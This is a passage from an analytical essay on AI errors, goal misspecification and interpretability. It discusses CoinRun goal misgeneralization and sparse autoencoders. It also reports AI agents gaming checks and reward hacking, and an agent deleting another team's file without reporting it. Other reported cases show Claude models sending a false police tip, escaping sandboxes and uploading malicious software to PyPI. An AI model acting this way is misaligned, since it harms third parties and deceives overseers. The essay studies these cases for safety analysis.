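Models also make odd mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of the groups.

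That drop would have been larger if failures had been independent. Each group requires 16 correct answers, so the five models would then have averaged only about 60%. Instead, failures cluster on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries and got at least one right answer in four tries on 97.9% of questions, so repeating a question hardly helped. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

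The models mostly had the necessary abilities. In every group, each of the five best models could answer at least one variant. Failing one variant made a model only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one group about how objects are arranged, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although the models nearly always answered the other three correctly. About three-quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading a picture. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or solved a familiar puzzle without noticing that the question had changed it.

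These figures don't show how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People also made mistakes. They correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they tried, and nobody tested whether they would do so every time. But people and models tend to fail on different kinds of question. Models almost always got logical deduction right, though it was the hardest category for people, but often miscounted objects, which people found easy to count. People who rely on their own sense of what is difficult will therefore misjudge where a model needs checking.

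### How errors add up over long tasks

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete the task 99% of the time, the system would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that one error ruins the whole task, and that nothing catches errors along the way. Changing the last assumption can change the result a great deal:

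| What happens after an error | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing catches it | 37% |
| A check always catches it, and the system retries once with a fresh 99% chance | 99% |
| The same, but the check catches only 90% of errors | 90% |
| A check always catches it and the system can retry forever, but half of the errors recur every time | 61% |

Retries therefore help only if something can detect an error and the next try can turn out differently. A model that writes software can often run the program and detect a crash, but one that has miscounted the mugs in a picture may have nothing to check its answer against, and may make the same mistake on a second try. A model that checks its own answer can also miss an error for the same reason it made it. Kelly and colleagues cite research on longer tasks which found that AI agents' consistency from one run to the next has improved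 more slowly than their average accuracy.

Errors that recur can also make long tasks easier than the 37% suggests. If a network fails only at certain kinds of step, it may perfectly complete a task that contains none of them. Papazov and colleagues' networks take 50,070,010 steps to add two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines, and several of the networks got every step right. If each step had even a one-in-a-million chance of an independent error, a perfect run would practically never happen. The networks choose the highest-scoring symbol before writing anything down, so small errors in the scores don't change what they write and can't build up from step to step.

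### Whether other software is different

Ordinary software contains many approximations. In most programming languages, adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and calculators compute sines with formulas that are only nearly right. Some tasks have no exact version for a hand-written program to carry out. Doctors sometimes disagree about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, for example, so any program for finding it, trained or not, would be an approximation.

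The fifth premise is therefore false as a claim about all trained networks, because the clock network is exact. Where it is true, it usually fails to separate networks from other software. In practice, the difference is how people can describe the errors. Programmers can often prove a limit on the error of a sine function. The leap-year rule has no such limit, but its errors all fall on century years, so people who know this can safely use it for other years. Proofs of accuracy exist for some networks too, but nobody has one for a large language model answering questions about pictures. Its errors may be as rare as the leap-year rule's, but its users can't list the questions to avoid.

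## Which goal the network approximates, and how loosely

When a network fails to do what people wanted, the mistake may have occurred before training. People start with an intention, put part of it into words (the written specification), and then choose something a computer can score (the training objective). Training produces behaviour, and the network may also have acquired an aim that underlies this behaviour. An error can arise at any of the four links between intention and aim, but the fifth premise treats the whole gap as one error.

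| Link | What can go wrong | Can a readable program fail in the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | People leave out something they care about | Yes |
| Specification to training objective | The score is easier to raise than the task is to do | Yes, if it works to raise the same score |
| Training objective to behaviour | Several behaviours score equally well in training, and the network learns the wrong one | Yes, if it learns from the same examples |
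| Behaviour to acquired aim | The same good behaviour can serve different aims | Yes, but people could look up its aim |

### Failures that begin before training

A health service has one ambulance and wants nobody to wait more than 40 minutes for it, but has set a short program to station it where the average wait is lowest. Nine calls in ten come from a town, and the tenth comes from a village an hour away. From the town, the ambulance reaches callers there in 5 minutes and the village in 60, so the average wait is 10.5 minutes. From halfway, it reaches everyone in 30 minutes. The program therefore stations the ambulance in the town.

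Anyone can read this program, and it finds the exact minimum, but it misses the intended goal by 20 minutes for every caller in the village. Neither opacity nor gradient training causes this error. King Midas, in Russell's comparison, would have starved even if he had understood how the magic worked.

Language models take part of their specification from written instructions, which have gaps too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In the last case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and it landed on a page about an unsolved homicide. It used a Philadelphia police form to send a tip that it might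 have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A Korean summary of the report adds that Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the cases, though people set vague tasks every day. But an office worker with the same instructions would hardly have needed a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. People rely on one another to fill such gaps sensibly, and a network that fills them badly is flawed even if its instructions were also unclear.

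Builders and users may also want different things, and then it isn't obvious whose goal the network should match. Anthropic therefore distinguishes harmful compliance, where a model carries out a user's harmful request, from cases where the model pursues its own motivation.

### Scores that are easier to raise than the task is to do

Suppose people want a network to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and they reward it whenever the program sorts three test lists correctly. A program that just stores the three answers earns the full reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system passes the checks on a task without doing what the checks were meant to verify.

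Gradient training contributes to the problem because it strengthens whatever earns reward. If the network produces the cheat even occasionally, training will make it more common. But an automatic search through readable programs would find the same cheat, and probably sooner, since storing three answers is simpler than sorting. Opacity also isn't the main obstacle to catching the cheat, because people can read the program the network wrote even though they can't read the network itself.

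### A coin at the end of every level

A network can also learn the wrong thing even when the specification and the score are both right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, the only points available, and ends the level. A program generated the training levels at random but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

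After training, the network played these levels well. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the player's reach. The network still got past the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

The rewards could not have prevented this, because "reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same spot in every training level and earned the same 10 points. Training on more levels of the same kind would not have helped.

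A success rate can hide this sort of failure, because a player can hit the coin in passing without looking for it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained on 100,000 levels still got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, but a baseline agent, which the researchers used to estimate how often such accidental hits happen, got it 55.50% of the time. They thought the small difference might come from the trained network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

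Langosco and colleagues found that the network learned the intended goal much better if just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the network to handle coins placed anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner, and the network kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

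Nobody had to understand the network to apply these remedies. The failure came from examples that fitted two goals, and from whatever in gradient training led the network to the wrong one. Opacity did not cause the failure, but it helped to hide the problem until somebody moved the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour substitute goals that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often. In another of their games, the network earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the network made detours to collect keys it did not need.

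When two rules fit the same records, a network can also learn the one people intended, as Papazov and colleagues' networks did when they learned the general rule for addition instead of a faulty one. Sometimes it is unclear which result people should have wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the builders cared about colour or shape, which they never had to decide during training.

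### Whether the network has an aim at all

An agent that runs past a coin to the end of a level may be pursuing a goal or following a set of reflexes. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues proposed calculating how probable the observed path would be for an agent pursuing some goal and for a device with arbitrary fixed reactions. In a small grid world, one path led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. For a program that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.067. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger worlds, so it offers little help with chatbots.

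The CoinRun network doesn't have a single aim, even by generous standards. Training rewarded getting the coin, but two of the network's outputs learned different things. The actor, which chooses moves, learned to go right. The critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, learned to value the end wall. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor. The estimates were highest at the wall, and it made no discernible difference whether a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the critic's estimates favored staying beside it, but the actor ran straight through all 114 times it got there.

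Language models raise the same difficulty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the concern that models may learn to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the designers want, such a model behaves just like one that does what they want. The two differ only where the grader can be fooled or is absent.

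### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks. They then gave it reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also did worse on all of the researchers' tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage, which the coding tasks had never required.

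They then added ordinary safety training, using conversations. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model afterwards behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The article concludes that the model behaved when it sensed that someone was watching. A simpler possibility is that training on conversations improved the model's behaviour only in conversations, much as the CoinRun network was good at finding coins only at the right-hand end. More varied safety training did help.

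One remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. So the reward alone does not determine which aim a network acquires, because the same rewarded actions can leave it with very different dispositions, depending on what the training text implies about those actions.

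The researchers designed this experiment to produce the effect, supplying the cheats and choosing tasks where they worked. It shows that a small mismatch between score and intention can spread, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The misbehaviour in Anthropic's October 2026 report looks different. Most of those cases involve what the company calls persistence, in which Claude could not finish a task within the limits and got around them instead of stopping. Claude was pursuing the task that people had set, but gave too little weight to the limits.

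### Large differences between equally opaque models

Equally opaque networks fall short of their intended goals by very different amounts, so opacity does not determine the size of the shortfall. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to show how often 20 models cheat while working as agents on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google.

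The tests cover 25 scenarios, and each version of a scenario runs five times. In one scenario, the task was to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Versions of one company's model can differ nearly as much. Anthropic has tested its models in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with deliberate gaps that a model could use to get out. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%.

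Gradient training produced all of these networks, and nobody can fully explain any of them, so opacity alone does not determine how closely each one approximates its intended goal. Much of the difference presumably comes from what the companies trained their models on and how they scored it. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that adding more training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced a related fault, in which models interpret evidence in whatever way favours continuing a task. Opacity may still make some difference, but testing that would require a readable program that does the same work, and nobody has one.

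### Whether the measured rates carry over

A low rate of cheating in one set of tests may not predict the rate elsewhere. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios is consistent with a model that never cheats in 24 of them and cheats 20% of the time in the other. Someone whose work resembles that one scenario would encounter far more cheating than other users.

Cheating rates can also change a great deal when only the circumstances change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. When these agents moved to a new problem where no teammate's work was visible, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. Most agents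 copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A more alarming example comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic had not seen anything this serious in tests before release. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

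When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, twice its rate of misconduct in the weakened sandbox. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures too, because the models acted only after stating that the exercise was simulated, which it was. (Models that suspect a test may behave differently outside it.)

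Measured rates of cheating may be too low even for the test conditions. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting cheats that a program can reliably detect, but it measures only the use of those cheats. Harm could also increase even if the rate of cheating stays constant. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find cheats that are harder to detect and do more damage when they work.

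This reply applies the safety engineers' argument for the fourth premise to aims instead of answers. Opacity matters here because people who can't see what makes a network cheat don't know which conditions to test. But like the engineers' argument, the reply gives no reason to think the gap is large in conditions nobody has tested.

### How a small mistake in the goal can become a large loss

Suppose the error is small in every situation that people have tested. Whether this is good enough depends on what the system does with it. Exam scores are a fair guide to what pupils know, until a school sets out to raise the scores by any available means. Problems of this kind are called Goodhart effects, after the economist Charles Goodhart. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which all apply to exams:

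- Choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. If knowledge and luck contribute equally to the variation, pupils who score 20 points above average are typically only 10 points better.
- A relationship that holds for ordinary scores may break down for extreme ones.
- Raising the score directly, by leaking the questions for example, does not raise what pupils know.
- Pupils who know how the school will use the scores have a reason to cheat.

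Luck only makes the results look better than they are. The other mechanisms can leave pupils worse off than if the school had ignored the scores, because memorising leaked answers takes time away from learning.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied how much people can lose when an objective leaves out something they value. For example, a robot might divide up to 128 litres of water a day between a garden and a household. To the owner, one litre for either is worth 0 points. Each doubling adds a point and each halving takes one away, so 2 litres are worth 1 point and 64 litres are worth 6. The owner cares equally about both supplies, but the robot's score counts only the garden.

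| Garden (litres) | Household (litres) | Robot's score | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 5 | 11 |
| 64 | 64 | 6 | 12 |
| 112 | 16 | 6.81 | 10.81 |
| 127 | 1 | 6.99 | 6.99 |
| 127.999 | 0.001 | 7.00 | −2.97 |

At first the robot uses the 32 spare litres, and the owner gains. After that, every litre for the garden comes out of the household's supply. In the last step the robot's score rises by about 0.01 while the owner loses almost 10 points. The garden can never be worth more than 7, so it can't make up for a household supply that keeps halving.

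Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem generalises this. A person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot's score rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one, and the robot keeps changing the world until the score is as high as possible. The person will end up below any given level of well-being if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every such score, provided that the available resources don't allow any attribute to grow or shrink without limit while the person's well-being stays above some fixed level. The water example meets this condition.

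They also prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every ignored attribute in it is at its minimum. This is because, if any household water were left, the robot could raise its score by moving a little of it to the garden.

The proof does not involve neural networks and applies equally to a readable planner, so if the theorem describes a danger, transparency alone will not remove it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it can help to let the score refer to everything in the world that matters, or to have people revise the score as they see the results. An owner who checked after the first step could stop the robot at 64 litres each, the best possible division.

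### Leaving something out or weighing it wrongly

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputes that small errors in values must lead to disaster. Her 2022 essay "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" responds to Yudkowsky's argument that an AI whose values left out boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one excellent moment. Grace replies that this example shows the effect of removing one human value entirely, and is little evidence about smaller changes. She notes that a face without a nose looks terribly wrong, but networks that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. She also points out that people's values differ, so if an AI's values fell within the human range, the future it chose might be no worse than one chosen by another person.

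The water example supports her distinction. Suppose the robot's score counts both supplies but gives the garden twice the weight. The division that maximizes its score is then 85.3 litres for the garden and 42.7 for the household, which gives the owner a total of 11.83, just below the maximum of 12. Even with ten times the weight on the garden, the owner's total is 10.40. These losses are limited, whereas the owner can lose everything if the score omits one of the supplies.

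How a real network errs partly determines which picture fits it. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they have probably learned something about nearly everything people value, which favours Grace. But a model that has learned that something matters may still not act on it. The agent that deleted another team's file could surely have explained why one shouldn't, yet in that run the other team's needs had no visible effect on what it did.

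How closely a system's results match the intended goal also depends on how hard the system optimizes. A network that generates faces produces typical ones because it is trained to resemble the examples. But when Google's researchers searched for the pictures that a network scored highest as dumbbells, they got dumbbells with arms attached. Grace's comparison is therefore more convincing for systems that imitate people than for systems trained by reinforcement learning to get the highest score they can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the extreme case, in which the robot never stops short of the maximum.

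Finally, the theorem assumes that nobody changes the score. A household running out of water would normally intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to prevent people from intervening, so even an error noticed early might be permanent. Grace's argument is much stronger if people keep the ability to correct the system.

Opacity can make these questions harder to answer, though it doesn't decide any of them. A robot that ignores the household and a robot that weighs both supplies correctly would each begin by giving the 32 spare litres to the garden. An owner who couldn't read the robot's program and saw only that first step couldn't tell which robot they had.

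## How much of a network researchers can now read

If the owner in the water example had been able to read the robots' programs, it would have been easy to tell the robots apart. Reading a neural network in this way means finding out what its parts respond to and how they combine. For years, even finding out what the parts respond to looked hopeless in large networks. In the autumn of 2026, researchers argued publicly about whether it had been fairly easy all along.

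### Why single neurons looked unreadable

The simplest way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Researchers found neurons for curves and whiskers in image networks this way. But many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in Google's image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

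Language models looked less interpretable. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project the same year, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls both results in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

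### Storing three features in two numbers

Most researchers attributed these neurons to superposition, the overlapping storage that made the taxi network confuse intersections. Each feature has its own pattern of activation across many neurons, so a network can represent more features than it has neurons.

Two activations are enough to store three features, for example with these patterns:

| Feature | First activation | Second activation |
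|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 0 | −1 |

In many current networks, activations can be negative. To measure how strongly a feature is present, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's pattern, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. A picture of a cat produces the activations 0.87 and 0.5. The sum for "cat" is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1. The sums for "car" and "grass" are both −0.5, so they become zero. The network has identified the cat correctly, but anyone who studied only the second activation would find that it rises for both cats and cars.

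Features interfere with one another when they occur together. A picture with both a cat and a car gives the activations 0 and 1, and each feature scores only 0.5. If there is also grass, the patterns cancel completely and every score is zero. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once. Most probably are, since hardly any sentence is both in Hebrew and about DNA. Longer lists of activations can also represent many more features, because the number of patterns that barely interfere with one another grows exponentially with the length of the list.

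If features share neurons in this way, neurons are the wrong parts of a network to study. Many ways of assigning features to neurons would work about equally well, so researchers would learn almost nothing from knowing which features share a neuron.

### Rewriting activations as a longer list

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. Its training lowers the sum of two terms:

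loss = (rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the numbers in the list)

The second term is a penalty for using many entries, and λ sets how much it counts. In the example, the list would have three entries, and a picture of a cat would give roughly 1, 0 and 0. The autoencoder learns the cat's pattern without labels. Learning it reduces the penalty, because one entry can then represent what would otherwise take two. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of research papers, explains that sparsity makes it possible to tell which combination of features produced a given set of activations.

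In 2023 Anthropic's researchers broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal language, nutrition statements and Hebrew text. A rater who wasn't told which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. By 2024 the company had extracted up to 34 million features from one of its commercial models.

The list is only an approximate copy, though. With a cat and a car in the picture, it would contain 0.5 for each, and these rebuild the activations as 0 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated the effect of replacing the activations at a single point in a real language model using one of the best autoencoders then available. The model's predictions usually became about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even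 a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit requires replacing activations at several points.

Features that look interpretable can also be misleading. Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, still produce many features that score well on the usual measures of interpretability. Some of the structure researchers find may therefore come from the input text.

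In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions an assumption behind the method, that a feature is a fixed pattern whose size shows how strongly the feature is present. He found a pattern that made a language model perform one of four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it to the activations. He also found pairs of patterns where each pattern alone made the model perform one task, but adding both made it perform an unrelated one. Hewitt accepts that networks contain a surprising amount of the simple structure that autoencoders look for, but argues that researchers can't assume it is present in any particular case.

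### Following a computation from feature to feature

In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for showing how a network gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not show. The researchers replaced a model's neurons with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the neurons' output instead of rebuilding its own input. For a single prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and drew the strongest contributions as a diagram.

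Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently identified the state before naming its capital. The rhyme-planning experiment used the same method.

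Wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, the method adds the difference as an error term that nobody can interpret. When the researchers left these terms out of a smaller model, it predicted the same next word as the original in only about half of cases. The diagram also uses the connections made by attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, without explaining why attention made them. A forum post by nuppal (2026), *Tracing Feature Circuits*, describes an attempt to explain these connections in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by adding transcoders for the queries and keys that attention compares to connect words.

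Anthropic's researchers wrote that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts, most of them short, and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so this doesn't mean they understood a quarter of the model. Even in the successful cases, the diagrams captured only part of the computation, and a person needed hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

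Each diagram also describes a single prompt. A general account would have to describe the connections between features on every prompt, which is difficult even with a perfect list of features, because the weights also contain connections the network has no use for. In the example with two activations, one such connection makes every cat contribute −0.5 to the score for "car". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies these accidental connections in a one-layer transformer by measuring how much each connection changes the output and whether the change helps. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused over millions of words because the features they connect were never active together. Someone who read the weights directly would see all of these connections and could easily mistake them for part of the computation.

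### Sparse networks, split weights and the Jacobian lens

Some researchers have tried to avoid the tangle during training. In November 2025, OpenAI described small language models trained with all but about one in a thousand weights forced to zero. Each neuron has few connections, so the circuits are small enough to draw. One model's task is to close quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. Early in the network, one neuron detects quotation marks and another signals whether they are single or double. Later, the attention mechanism copies the type of the opening mark. This is close to a full explanation of how the model does the task, but such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, which makes it too expensive to build a leading chatbot this way.

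Goodfire has worked on parameter decomposition, a method that splits up the weights of ordinary networks instead of their activations. It expresses each layer's weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the layer's input and adds another to its output. The method looks for pieces such that, for any single input, removing all but a few leaves the network's output nearly unchanged. Because the pieces add up to the original weights, researchers avoid studying an inexact copy, as they do with an autoencoder. They can still introduce errors when they decide which pieces to leave out.

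Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from 2026, shows which words a model represents partway through its computation, without tracing each step. A Jacobian is a table of rates like those in gradient training, except that each rate measures how much an output would change if an activation, not a weight, rose slightly. If raising an activation by 0.01 typically raises the score of the word "Texas" by 0.03, the rate is 3. When that activation is 2 on some prompt, it adds 6 to the lens's score for "Texas". The lens averages these rates over many texts, adds up the contributions of all the activations for each word and lists the highest-scoring words.

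The average can be poor where the rates vary a lot, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort activations into clusters, calculate separate rates for each cluster and give little weight to the clusters that produce noise. Their version more reliably shows the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. The lens still describes activations only in terms of words the model could output, so it may miss anything that has no word of its own.

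### The claim that networks are already clean

Cammarata argues in his essay that much of this machinery was unnecessary. He thinks researchers misread their evidence for superposition, including examples he had helped to find, and that neurons are the right parts to study after all.

In InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of space caused superposition in small networks, their neurons should have combined unrelated things. Instead, those neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network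 had neurons for particular kinds.

Cammarata thinks the best-known examples had ordinary explanations. The neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both have. In a 2019 example, a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons, as though it were stored there for later layers to read out. Cammarata reports that nothing later in the network reads out that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

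For language models, he offers a preliminary estimate based on Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two sides, or poles, separately:

- About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- About 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

He attributes the offshoots to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these responses were unrelated.

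The percentages depend on what counts as a single function. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one function depends on how weak a response one counts. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figures as a rough guide. The retrained image network is stronger evidence, because changing the design while keeping everything else fixed tests his explanation directly. That experiment doesn't show that language models work the same way.

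### Tests on language models

In November, Goodfire published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on a newer Qwen model. This model sorts its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of these experts for each word. The researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

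They then traced what activates each neuron and what later neurons do with its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others, though the researchers found some that really are polysemantic. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model that had read the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
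- When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted values guessed from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage. This applies to strong activations.
- Text written from the description could activate the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

The second test is the most informative. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a vague description such as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most of it. Substituting values guessed from the description tests whether the description can replace the neuron, and it fails to reproduce about a quarter of the neuron's function.

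Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as autoencoder features do. They traced circuits through the neurons directly, which avoids the error terms that come from replacing the neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model activates on questions about password cracking and about who wrote the Gospels. It makes the model more likely to output "John", which fits both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the Gospel of John. The neuron would look clearly polysemantic if one considered only what activates it. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

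Older networks may be different. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, certain weighted mixtures of neurons gave more complete explanations than single neurons, and that people found them clearer. AlexNet predates the design improvements that Cammarata credits, so this result is compatible with his account, but it rules out generalizing to all networks.

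The sparsity result came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models. For each, the researchers worked out how many neurons it must keep per word (strictly, per word fragment) if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. Across Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows much faster, so the number needed rises:

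| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per word | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

They also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of neurons leaves out an expert that runs on every word. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the same model's active neurons, though ranking all the neurons together would require only 12%.

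The post's evidence does not fully support its title. These measurements show how many neurons matter for a word, but a neuron that matters often can still have a single clear function. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure separately but had not done so by late November. Still, the count of 286,000 neurons per word is discouraging for anyone hoping to explain an answer completely.

### Superposition in one part of the network

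Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, the shared list of activations that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons of the MLP layers.

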